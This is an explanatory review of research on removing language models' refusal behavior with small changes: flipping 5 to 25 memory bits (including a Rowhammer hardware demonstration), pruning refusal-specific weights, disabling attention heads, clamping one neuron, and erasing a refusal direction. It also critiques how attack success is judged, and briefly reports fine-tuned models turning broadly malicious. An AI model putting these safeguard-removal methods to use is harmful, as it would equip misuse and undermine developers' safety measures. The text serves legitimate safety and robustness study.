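# How few weight or bit changes remove a language model's safety behavior

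## What does it mean to remove a model's safety behavior, and how are small changes counted?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its developer usually trains it to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. A model's safety behavior is whatever its developer trained it to do to avoid harm, and most studies measure it as refusal of harmful requests. Researchers have removed this behavior by flipping 5 to 25 bits in a computer's memory, by suppressing one hidden unit, by erasing one direction in the model's internal activity, and by training the model on ten examples. Each change is small by its own measure, but counts of bits, hidden units, directions and examples can't be converted into one another. Researchers also don't always mean the same thing when they write that they removed a model's safety.

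### Weights, activations and layers

A language model's file contains a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The models discussed here have from about a hundred million to several hundred billion of them. Training sets the weights, and after that they are the same for every user and every question.

To answer a question, the model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes new numbers from the old ones and the weights. The numbers produced while the model processes a text are called activations, and they differ from one text to the next.

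Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (MLP) works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation as two additions:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x' = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations that enters the layer and $x'$ is the list that leaves it. Each part of the layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream. A neuron is one hidden unit inside a layer. A direction is a line in the space of all possible activation lists. If the list has 4,096 numbers, that space has 4,096 dimensions, and the position of the activations along the line can track a concept or a behavior.

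A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on new examples, by supplying example answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. This later stage includes the safety training that teaches the model to refuse requests, and the refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. A company that hosts a model can add separate filters, but these are not part of the weights file.

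### One number in sixteen bits

Computers often store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent $e$, and ten for a fraction $m$. For ordinary numbers the stored value is

$$(-1)^s \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right) \times 2^{\,e-15}$$

Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, use the weight -0.1094 as an example. Its sign bit is 1, its exponent is 11 and its fraction is 768, which together represent $-1.75 \times 2^{-4}$. Flipping one bit in the fraction can turn 768 into 896, which changes the weight by 7%, to $-1.875 \times 2^{-4}$, or about -0.117. Flipping one bit in the exponent can turn 11 into 27, which changes the weight to $-1.75 \times 2^{12}$, or -7168, 65,536 times its old value. The number of flipped bits therefore limits how many weights have changed, but gives very little information about how much any of them has changed.

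### Four different outcomes

A changed model may stop refusing but stay competent, which matters most for misuse. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured willingness and knowledge separately in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing safeguards hardly changed it. The test recorded which answer letter had the highest probability, so it could measure a model's knowledge even if the model was inclined to refuse.

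A model that stays competent after its refusal behavior is removed can still change in other ways. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two recent models with versions from which a third party had erased refusal. All four predicted whether Warsaw stocks would rise or fall each week, a task the originals never refused, and made 21,600 predictions in total. The edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. Their stated confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. The same third party edited both models, so its editing method may account for part of the effect.

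A model can also stop refusing because the changes have destroyed its general abilities. *SBFA* (2025) reports single bit flips that cut the accuracy of language models to nearly zero. *SilentStriker* (2025) contrasts three flips that make a model's output incoherent with the fewer than 25 that remove refusal and leave performance largely intact. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped bits at random, at a rate of three per 10,000, in a small model of 125 million weights and found rare collapses, some of them traceable to one bit. The single-bit results do not show that one flip can produce a willing and capable assistant, because they count the flips needed to break a model, not the flips needed to remove its refusals and keep it capable.

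Failing to refuse harmful requests is different from having harmful aims. A model that answers everything will help a user who wants to do harm, but that alone does not make it give malicious answers to innocent questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, count a model as misaligned if its answers show an intent to harm or control people, or promote illegal or unethical acts. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. Its 7% misalignment score came from a few narrow areas, and it showed no general misalignment. After they fine-tuned it on thousands of pieces of bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, as did the ordinary safety-trained version after the same fine-tuning.

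Finally, a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, either by leaving it out of the training text or by making the model unlearn it afterwards. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply it, even if it does not refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning restored unlearned capabilities. Restoring capabilities is different from removing refusal, which leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the number of bits needed for one cannot be used to estimate the number needed for the other.

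### The units

| Unit | What it is | What one unit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bit | One stored binary digit | Exactly one weight, by a sliver or by a factor of 65,536 |
| Weight | One stored number, here of 16 bits | Only itself; the count leaves out how far it moved |
| Neuron | One hidden unit inside a layer (some pruning papers use the word for a single weight) | One activation per token, which thousands of weights help to compute or pass on |
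| Direction, or rank | A line in the space of activations; rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix, or a change to it, acts | Potentially every weight in every matrix that writes to the residual stream |
| Training example | One text to learn from, usually a request with an answer | Every weight slightly, or only a small set of added weights |
| Training step | One adjustment of the weights, computed from one or more examples | The same weights again; ten examples can serve for many steps |

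Rank causes the most confusion, because a low-rank change can be described with few numbers and still alter many weights. Layers store their weights in matrices, and a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-one change to it is the product of a single column and a single row, so 8,192 numbers describe the change completely, but it can alter all 16.8 million weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares edits of rank one to six with edits of rank 50 on current models. Even rank 50 is low for a matrix of this size, but none of these edits is small when measured by the number of weights changed.

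Which change looks smallest therefore depends on how we measure it. Coalson and colleagues compared their bit flips with erasing one direction on the same ten models. The flips changed at most 25 weights in any model, while the erasure changed between 0.7 and 23.4 billion. But accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.3 points after the flips and only 0.2 points after the erasure. The researchers attribute this difference to the flips having to change each of a few weights drastically, whereas an edit to billions of weights can produce the same shift in behavior through many small changes.

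Training examples are even harder to place on the scale because they cause a change but don't measure its size. Full fine-tuning on ten examples can slightly change every weight in the model, while low-rank fine-tuning on the same ten keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In either case, the size of the change to the weights depends on the number and size of the training steps. These counts also leave out the effort of finding the change. Coalson and colleagues needed about nine days on one graphics processor to find 25 suitable bits in a model with seven billion weights.

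### Measuring success, and measuring what remains

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered instead of refused. The judge is nearly always a program, either a list of phrases or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, spell the definition out for $n$ requests, with up to $K$ answers allowed to each:

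$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

$J$ is the judge's verdict on answer $y_{it}$ to request $q_i$. A request counts as a success if the judge accepts even one answer, so the success rate rises with the number of attempts even when the model is unchanged. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to an unaltered Llama 2 model from 2023, 100 times each, a phrase-matching judge counted a success for all 50 and a stricter judge for half of them.

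Phrase matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal, such as an apology. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into less common languages scored 96.0% by this method and 2.7% with the stricter judge. The scores differed often because the model only translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed. Two years earlier, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) had found that the evaluation methods of the time overstated success compared with human judgment. Phrase matching did better on models with edited weights, where Young found that it agreed on average with an automatic judge, although the two differed by a mean of 7 points on individual models.

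Judges that read the whole answer also make mistakes, and some of these matter a good deal for studies of weight changes. A damaged model may repeat one word for a paragraph. The judge that Coalson and colleagues used often marked such repetition as harmful, probably because it contained no explicit refusal, and they concluded that the success rates of a cruder bit-flip method were inflated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against more than 6,000 human labels of answers from models under attack and found the judges little better than chance. However, people labeled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the judges might do better on a full set of answers.

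Judges can also undercount compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had several judges sort the same 900 answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. One small judge model found no cases of compliance, while a larger one found 179. The small judge still agreed with a reference judge on 78% of the answers, because most of them were plain refusals. The failure was clear from the counts for each category but not from the overall agreement rate.

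Success rates also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text). When Arditi and colleagues erased one direction in a Llama 2 model, the success rate was 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. So a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the judge, the number of attempts and the prompt, and a high rate is weak evidence until someone has checked whether the answers address the requests.

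Utility, the second half of the measurement, is how well the changed model still does ordinary tasks. Researchers usually report the change in accuracy on standard tests, which can miss damage. In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, fine-tuned models kept their multiple-choice scores, but their open-ended answers to harmless questions typically scored 10 to 30 points lower. Erasing a direction did not have this effect.

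Ordinary tests also leave open whether the newly permitted answers are any good. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this as the fraction of accuracy lost relative to the same model before it learned to refuse:

$$\text{tax} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the answers after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy of the original unaligned model}}$$

A jailbreak is any method of getting past refusal, and it can make a model's answers much less accurate. Young cites jailbreaks that cut accuracy by up to 92% in models trained to refuse harmless topics, which let researchers check the answers. Young also cites an edit that raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely improved the model's performance on a security task, where its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

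### Three settings

Which unit matters depends on what the person making the change can access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter as many weights as they like, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy or force a filter onto it. It therefore makes little practical difference whether a method changes 20 weights or 20 billion. The method's cost and the quality of the resulting model matter instead.

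A fine-tuning service is more restrictive because the customer never touches the weights. The customer sends training examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model and runs it. The number of examples matters because a short list costs little and gives the provider less to inspect. Safety can also weaken when a customer who intends no harm trains on innocuous data, so Dombrowski and colleagues tested harmless training sets alongside a harmful one.

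In the remaining setting, an operator hosts a model for others and an attacker corrupts the copy in memory while it runs. Coalson and colleagues assume the attacker and operator rent time on the same graphics processor, and that error-correcting memory, which can detect and repair some flips, is off. The attacker uses Rowhammer, a hardware effect in which repeated access to memory flips bits in neighboring cells. Only some cells are susceptible, so the attacker cannot edit billions of weights, and the number of bits the attack must flip becomes a real constraint. The damage affects every user whose requests go to that copy and lasts until the operator reloads the weights.

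## How many flipped bits are enough?

The search for small, damaging sets of bits began with image classifiers, and its aim was to ruin them. Neural networks had a reputation for tolerating damage. One earlier classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, looked at the opposite case, a single flip in the worst possible place. They scored each flip by the relative accuracy drop:

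$$\text{RAD} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% is a relative drop of 0.5. The researchers tested 19 classifiers. In the eight smallest, which had between about 22,000 and 86,000 weights, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. Doing this for the larger networks would have taken years, so they used shortcuts and samples instead. Most of the 19 had at least one weight in which a single flip removed more than 90% of the classifier's accuracy. They estimated that 40 to 50% of all weights contained a bit whose flip would remove more than 10% of it.

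These classifiers stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping one bit in this format can turn 0.15625 into about $5 \times 10^{37}$. Hong and colleagues traced the damage to such jumps. When they capped the activations in one network, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47% to 3%.

Bit flips can ruin a model without changing any weight by a huge amount. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed this in *Bit-Flip Attack*, using weights stored as small integers, which cannot leave a fixed range. In ResNet-18, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. A hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number of flips needed also varied widely between runs. For one smaller network, it ranged from 14 to 50 over five runs that differed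 only in the sample of images used to choose the flips. A published flip count therefore depends on the search as well as the model.

Removing a language model's refusals is a narrower goal than ruining a classifier, because the bit flips have to change how the model responds to harmful requests while leaving nearly all of its other behavior unchanged.

### Five to 25 flips

Coalson and colleagues were the first to show that a few bit flips could remove a model's safety behavior, in a 2024 paper revised in 2025. They tested ten open-weight models from five families, all released in 2023 or 2024, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They used a judge model to classify each answer to 159 harmful requests as harmful or not, and measured utility on eight ordinary tasks.

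| Model (billions of weights) | Later training | Bits flipped | Success before | Success after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 (7) | Examples | 5 | 12.0% | 94.3% | −1.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (7) | Examples | 12 | 18.2% | 93.1% | −2.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (13) | Examples | 20 | 10.7% | 90.6% | −4.1 |
| Llama 2 (7) | Examples, preferences | 25 | 1.3% | 86.8% | −1.9 |
| Llama 2 (13) | Examples, preferences | 18 | 3.1% | 85.5% | −4.2 |
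| Llama 3 (8) | Examples, preferences | 20 | 6.3% | 86.8% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 (70) | Examples, preferences | 18 | 8.2% | 98.1% | −2.6 |
| Tulu 3 (8) | Examples, preferences | 13 | 8.2% | 86.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2 (1.5) | Examples, preferences | 25 | 9.4% | 80.5% | −4.1 |
| Qwen2 (7) | Examples, preferences | 25 | 13.8% | 93.1% | −1.0 |

On average, the attack success rate rose from 9.1% to 89.6%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell 2.3 points from 61.6%. Flipping 18 of the largest model's approximately 1.1 trillion bits was enough to remove its safety behavior.

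The researchers chose the bits one at a time, re-evaluating the changed model after each flip and skipping flips that would have worsened its ordinary answers. This search proves that five flips are enough for the older Vicuna model, but not that five is the minimum, because nobody can test every set of four bits among more than 100 billion.

In the Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, success rose unevenly. It went from 1.3% with no flips to 62.9% after ten, jumping suddenly at the sixth, and reached 86.8% after 25. The last five flips added only about five points. Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 50.3% over the whole sequence.

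The researchers read the answers and found that the models rarely agreed to a request and then refused it. The few repetitive answers still contained harmful content. The answers most resembled those of models from which the researchers had erased a refusal direction, although their analysis of activations suggests that flipping bits works differently from erasing the direction.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to bit flips among these ten, although earlier work on classifiers had suggested that larger networks resist them better, perhaps because they have more redundant weights. The attack's success rate fell slightly with size in Vicuna and Llama 2 and rose in Llama 3 and Qwen2. The drop from 93.1% to 90.6% between the two Vicuna 1.5 models was a difference of four out of 159 requests.

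The number of flips needed varied more with training than with model size, but the difference was small. The three Vicuna models, trained only on example answers, needed 5 to 20 flips, about 12 on average. The seven models from four other families, trained on people's preferences between answers as well, needed 13 to 25, about 21 on average. Coalson and colleagues conclude that more alignment training gives slightly more resistance. But the ranges overlap, and all the models without preference training were Vicuna, so something else about Vicuna could be responsible.

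### Flips that help alone may not help together

Coalson and colleagues found that two flips that each bring the model closer to compliance may stop doing so in combination. Each flip changes the model, so a score computed before the flip can be wrong afterward. This is why they chose the bits one at a time, although scoring every bit once and flipping the best 25 would be much faster.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, give a simple case from image classifiers. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Reversing the sign of weight $i$ changes the sum by $-2w_ix_i$, and reversing two signs changes it by

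$$\Delta y = -2\,(w_i x_i + w_j x_j)$$

Suppose the first product is 3 and the second is −2. The first flip alone changes the sum by −6 and the second alone by +4, but together they change it by only −2. The researchers show this with a filter that detects horizontal edges. One flip made it useless, and a second flip in the same filter restored part of its function.

Flips can also reinforce each other. If a signal $x$ passes through weight $w_1$ in one layer and $w_2$ in the next, and flips add $a$ to the first and $b$ to the second, the output changes by

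$$(w_1 + a)(w_2 + b)\,x - w_1 w_2 x = (a w_2 + b w_1 + ab)\,x$$

The term $ab$ appears only when both flips are present, so a test of either flip alone would miss it. If both changes are large, $ab$ can outweigh the other two terms. A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so this is only the simplest version of the effect.

Two other studies show signs of such interactions. In one of 60 runs by Rakin and colleagues (2019), the search flipped a bit and later flipped it back, so it made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) took bits that several methods had picked to work as a group and tested each alone. Of the 64 bits that the 2019 method picked in a Llama 2 model, 60 reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth when flipped singly. In a Mistral model of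 about the same size, however, 44 of the 64 reduced accuracy by at least half.

An inspector therefore can't clear a model by testing its bits individually, because a harmless flip may be one step in a harmful sequence. The 25 flips are one combination that works, not 25 separate weak points, because the later flips were chosen for a model that the earlier ones had already changed.

### Flips found on a relative

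An attacker may not have the exact weights of the model a company runs, but companies often build on published models. Coalson and colleagues tested whether a sequence of bit flips found on one model works at the same positions in another.

Applying flips found on one model to another worked best between two stages of the same model. Flips found on a version of Tulu 3 that had only learned from examples had a 70.4% success rate on the finished version, compared with 86.8% for flips chosen on the finished version itself. Flips found on a Vicuna model had a 49.1% success rate on the Llama 2 model that shares its pre-training.

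Flips transferred between more distantly related models had success rates of 19.5% and 16.4%. The unmodified target models answered 18.2% and 13.8% of the harmful requests, so the transferred flips did almost nothing. One pair had the same architecture but different pre-training, and the other came from the same family but differed in size. Transfer seems to depend on whether the two models started from the same trained weights, which is a reasonable reading, but four pairs are too few to establish it.

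### The hardware demonstration

Most bit-flip studies change the bits in software and assume that an attacker could do the same in memory. Coalson and colleagues also carried out the whole attack with Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. They tried one model from each of the five families, and attack success rates ranged from 69.2% to 91.2% after 19 to 25 flips. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average, one point more than in software, probably because the hardware limited the choice of bits and the models needed a few more flips.

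In the part of the memory they examined, the researchers found only ten places where a bit would flip, and they used two. Two were enough because the system moved the model in and out of the card's memory, so different weights occupied the same cells at different times. One faulty cell can therefore flip more than one of the model's bits, and memory with very few weak cells may still be vulnerable.

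The attack required a shared graphics card with error correction off and a system that moved idle models into main memory to make room for others. The attacker also had to know the model's weights and influence where the system placed them in memory. An ordinary user's privileges are enough for this, unless the service gives each customer a separate card.

### Weights stored in fewer bits

Operators often compress a model by quantizing it, which means storing its weights in eight or four bits instead of 16. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) compared three models in four formats and allowed up to 150 bit flips. Before any flips, jailbreak success rates were between 3.8% and 17.6%.

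| Storage format | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights), after 25 / 150 flips | Llama 3 (8 billion), after 25 / 150 flips | Phi-4-mini, after 25 / 150 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 86.8% / 84.9% | 79.2% / 93.1% | 91.8% / 86.8% |
| 8-bit floating point | 13.2% / 57.2% | 3.1% / 1.3% | 17.0% / 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer | 51.6% / 86.2% | 25.8% / 74.2% | 32.1% / 79.9% |
| 4-bit integer | 84.3% / 84.9% | 41.5% / 84.9% | 80.5% / 81.1% |

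The first row supports the earlier result. A different group, using its own search, needed about the same number of flips on Llama 3, and Phi-4-mini, released in 2025, was no harder to change than the older models. Scores again rose unevenly, with Llama 3 going from 13.2% after ten flips to 69.8% after fifteen. Early flips could also lower the score. For the 8-bit integer version of Llama 3.2, it fell from 17.6% to 3.1% after five flips and then rose past 50% by the 25th.

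The 8-bit formats gave real resistance at 25 flips. By 150, the integer version had mostly lost it, while the floating-point version of Llama 3 was still refusing nearly everything. (The abstract puts 8-bit integers below 50% at 25 flips and 8-bit floating point below 65% at 150. The detailed results go slightly over both limits.)

The size of the change one flip can make can help explain why 16-bit models lost their safety behavior after fewer flips than 8-bit models. In 16-bit floating point, one flip can multiply a weight by 65,536. An 8-bit integer format divides the range of the weights into steps, each 1/127 of the largest weight in its group, and one flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of that largest weight. The limit is almost the same in a 4-bit format, at eight steps of 1/7, or 1.14 times the largest weight, so it can't explain why 4-bit models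 needed fewer flips than 8-bit ones.

The study also let the search change whole weights freely instead of flipping single bits. In 16-bit versions of Llama 3.2 and Phi-4-mini, changing five weights gave success rates of 83.0% and 82.4%, but flipped 42 and 44 bits. At 25 changes, the two approaches had similar success, although the freely changed weights differed from the originals in about 190 bits. Changing whole weights can therefore take fewer weights but more bits.

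Someone might also tamper with a 16-bit model and then compress it. Zahran and colleagues tested this on two models after 150 bit flips. Conversion to eight bits barely weakened the attack, but conversion to four bits cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 39.6% in one model and from 86.8% to 62.3% in the other.

These numbers call for more caution than those of Coalson and colleagues. The study reports success rates but no test of ordinary ability, so some of the models that stopped refusing may also have become incoherent. The judges also disagreed, sometimes by a wide margin. On the 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 3 with no bits flipped, two judges marked fewer than 4% of the answers as harmful, and a third marked 59.7%.

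### One and two flips

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report large effects from one or two flips, far fewer than 25, but most of them measured effects other than the loss of safety behavior. *TFL* (2026), a paper about steering a model's answers through bit flips, describes existing attacks on language models as mostly degrading overall performance, with no control over specific outputs.

*SBFA* is the clearest example, covering seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In the 16-bit versions, one flip cut scores on a four-option test from between 53% and 77% to zero. Guessing would score about 25%, so zero suggests that the models no longer gave usable answers. Each of these models had between 8 and 53 different flips, any one of which could push it below chance. The altered weight always stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a collapse doesn't require an unusually large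 weight.

Galil and colleagues flipped two bits in a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and its accuracy on 50 mathematics problems fell from 78% to 0%. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The two flips were in different subnetworks, and many tokens would have passed through neither. The researchers think the damage spread because later tokens use the corrupted activations of earlier ones. The model then repeated one sentence over and over, promising help with the solution. A judge that only checked for refusals would have counted that as compliance.

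The single flips that Wang and colleagues tested varied much more in their effects. They took 64 bits from each of five selection methods in each of three models, 960 selections in all. About 78% of these flips lowered the model's accuracy by less than a tenth, and 13% lowered it by at least half, nearly all of them in Mistral. Some flips made the model give mostly one output, often a line break or a blank, whatever the question was. Others were harder to notice. In Llama 2, at least 14 flips lowered accuracy by less than a tenth even though the model now gave the same answer to more than half of the multiple-choice questions. These tests could not show a loss of refusal, because all three were base models without safety training.

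The closest thing to a two-bit removal of refusal comes from a comparison by Coalson and colleagues. They adapted the older method for classifiers, which made no attempt to protect the model's other abilities. On the Qwen2 model with seven billion weights, two flips reached a success rate of 81.8% and lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. On the largest Llama 3 model, two flips reached only 45.9% and lowered accuracy by 40 points, while 18 flips chosen more carefully reached 98.1% and lowered it by 2.6 points. They considered the older method's success rates inflated by repetitive nonsense, so the Qwen2 result is weak evidence that two flips can be enough. Five is the smallest number of flips for which the study shows both high compliance and nearly intact accuracy.

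Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one flipped bit can make a model answer ordinary questions by declaring that humans should be exterminated. They searched compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek models for bits that, when flipped, cause factual errors, weak reasoning or harmful content. They report that 91.2% of the samples in the harmful group got past the model's safety barriers.

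That group's mean accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 57.3% for models with random flips, and the paper calls the effect "comprehensive collapse." Flipping a single bit through Rowhammer cut accuracy from 73.5% to zero. It is also unclear how many bits were flipped to produce the 91.2%, because the description of the experiment mentions groups of "500-bit flip units."

The printed example is even weaker. The user told the model to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated, rather than asking an ordinary question. The unaltered model didn't refuse. It talked about the extinction of species and suggested that the user might have science fiction in mind. After the flip, the model argued for the premise. Its answer also called humans the earliest form of life on Earth.

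## How many weights or neurons does refusal depend on?

Coalson and colleagues changed at most 25 weights to stop a model from refusing, but flipping one bit could make a weight 65,536 times as large. Their counts measure the smallest change they could find and don't show how many weights are involved when an unaltered model refuses. To study that, researchers usually delete or disable part of a model and check whether it still refuses.

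### Weights that matter for refusal and little else

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama 2 chat models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion weights. These weights are hard to isolate because refusing also takes general ability. A model has to understand that a request asks for steps to commit fraud, and recognize that fraud is illegal, before it can write a sensible refusal. The weights used for that understanding will look important for refusal, but deleting them would also damage the model's other abilities.

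The researchers therefore ranked every weight twice, by its importance for refusing harmful requests and by its importance for following ordinary instructions. They deleted only the weights that ranked high on the refusal list and did not rank high on the ordinary one:

$$S = S_{\text{refusal}} \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Deleting a weight here means setting it to zero. (The paper calls each single weight a neuron.)

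In the smaller model, deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to nearly 100% on 100 harmful requests. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer about four, so guessing would score between 35% and 40%. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove more than a third of the model's margin over guessing.

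The researchers also tested the edited models against two kinds of attack. One adds a string of characters that makes refusal less likely, and the other changes how the model samples its answers and allows five attempts. Deleting less than 1% of the weights compromised safety under these attacks, while accuracy stayed above 53%.

They did the same with ranks. Each matrix had up to 4,096 ranks, and removing fewer than 100 greatly increased attack success. In one version of the model, attacks succeeded 71% of the time in ordinary use, 97% with the added characters and 91% with altered sampling, while accuracy stayed at 58%. The figure of over 90% therefore doesn't apply to this version in ordinary use.

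Separating the two lists was necessary to remove refusals without a large loss of accuracy. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly the level of guessing. Removing only the top rank cut accuracy to 38%. Such a model may fail to refuse because it can no longer write a grammatical refusal. The researchers' measure would still count this as a success, since it was based only on whether refusal phrases were missing.

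Three percent of a model with 7 billion weights is about 200 million weights, eight million times as many as Coalson and colleagues changed. Deleting a weight removes only its contribution, which is usually very small, while a bit flip can add an enormous new one. The 200 million is also an upper limit from one method of choosing weights, so refusal may need fewer.

The same study also found that information about whether a request is harmful is spread throughout the network, including in parts that contribute little to refusal. More than half of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that bring in information from earlier tokens) had activations that let a simple classifier separate harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the heads whose activations best separated the requests removed less refusal, for the same loss of ability, than deleting the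 selected weights.

### Disabling attention heads

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), disabling one attention head, about 0.006% of the weights (roughly 400,000), raised the attack success rate of a Llama 2 chat model from 4% to 64%. In a Vicuna model the rate rose from 27% to 55%. The researchers picked the head separately for each harmful request, so these rates combine results from many different edits. When they picked one head for a whole set of requests, the attack success rate reached 72%.

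The study disabled heads in two ways: making a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it output an average over them, or shrinking its output to almost nothing. Averaging damaged safety more in both models. If refusal simply needed the head's contribution, removing it should have done at least as much damage. An uninformative signal may disrupt the later layers more than a missing one.

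Disabling attention heads does not always make a model give useful harmful answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that Llama 3 began to give high-quality harmful answers with 50 heads disabled. Qwen instead increasingly replied that it was sorry but didn't know what the user meant. These replies made up 0% of its answers with 50 heads disabled, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A judge that searches for apologies would count them as refusals, and a judge that searches for useful harmful content would count them as failed attacks, even though the model's safety behavior is no longer intact.

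### One neuron held at a fixed value

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026), a study from Apple, changes the fewest components of any work in this literature. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. In each model, they chose one feed-forward neuron and held its activation constant for every token of the request and the answer.

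They then tried 100 harmful requests that they hadn't used to choose the neuron or the value. On average, a language model judged 91.7% of the answers to be coherent and not refusals, and a separate safety classifier flagged 91.9% as unsafe. Erasing a refusal direction throughout the network gave almost the same results on these models, 93.1% and 91.6%.

The fixed value lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge by 8.8 points on average, and by 18.2 points in the largest model. Scores on school mathematics fell by 1.2 points. Kazemi and colleagues also tried a gentler version, which pushed the neuron hard only when the request had activated it strongly. This kept the success rate at 90.4% and reduced the drop in general knowledge scores to 0.6 points.

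None of this changes a stored weight. The model's file stays as it was, and the person making the change must control the software that runs the model and intervene at every token. One neuron also reaches a long way. It adds its activation $h$, multiplied by a list of weights $w$, to the residual stream. Holding the activation at a value $m$ changes that running sum by

$$(m - h)\,w$$

at every token. In a model of ordinary size, $w$ has thousands of entries, so one altered activation shifts thousands of others.

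The researchers describe this as suppressing the neuron, but they did more than switch it off (set $m$ to zero). In all seven models, the chosen value had the opposite sign from the neuron's normal response to harmful requests and was well outside the range of that response. Such a large change to one neuron can remove refusal even if many neurons contribute equally to it, so the result can't prove that refusal depends mainly on that neuron. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 to a total when a request is harmful, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 50. Deleting any one neuron leaves a total of 99, and the model still refuses. Forcing one neuron to −60 brings the total down to 39, and the model complies.

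Real models are more complicated, but one finding in Qwen3-14B fits this picture. Forcing any one of three neurons was enough to remove refusal. This is easier to explain if refusal depends on a total that many parts contribute to, and each neuron can shift that total, than if refusal has a single location.

The chosen neurons were strongly active on harmful requests and nearly inactive on harmless ones. The Llama neuron responded to a question about how to murder someone but not to one about where to find a murder of crows. Kazemi and colleagues used these neurons to sort harmful requests from safe ones that resembled them, and compared the neurons with a dedicated classifier that has eight billion weights. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 96.9% of the time with the neuron in the smaller Llama model and 97.5% of the time with the classifier.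 The weakest of the seven neurons reached 85.3%.

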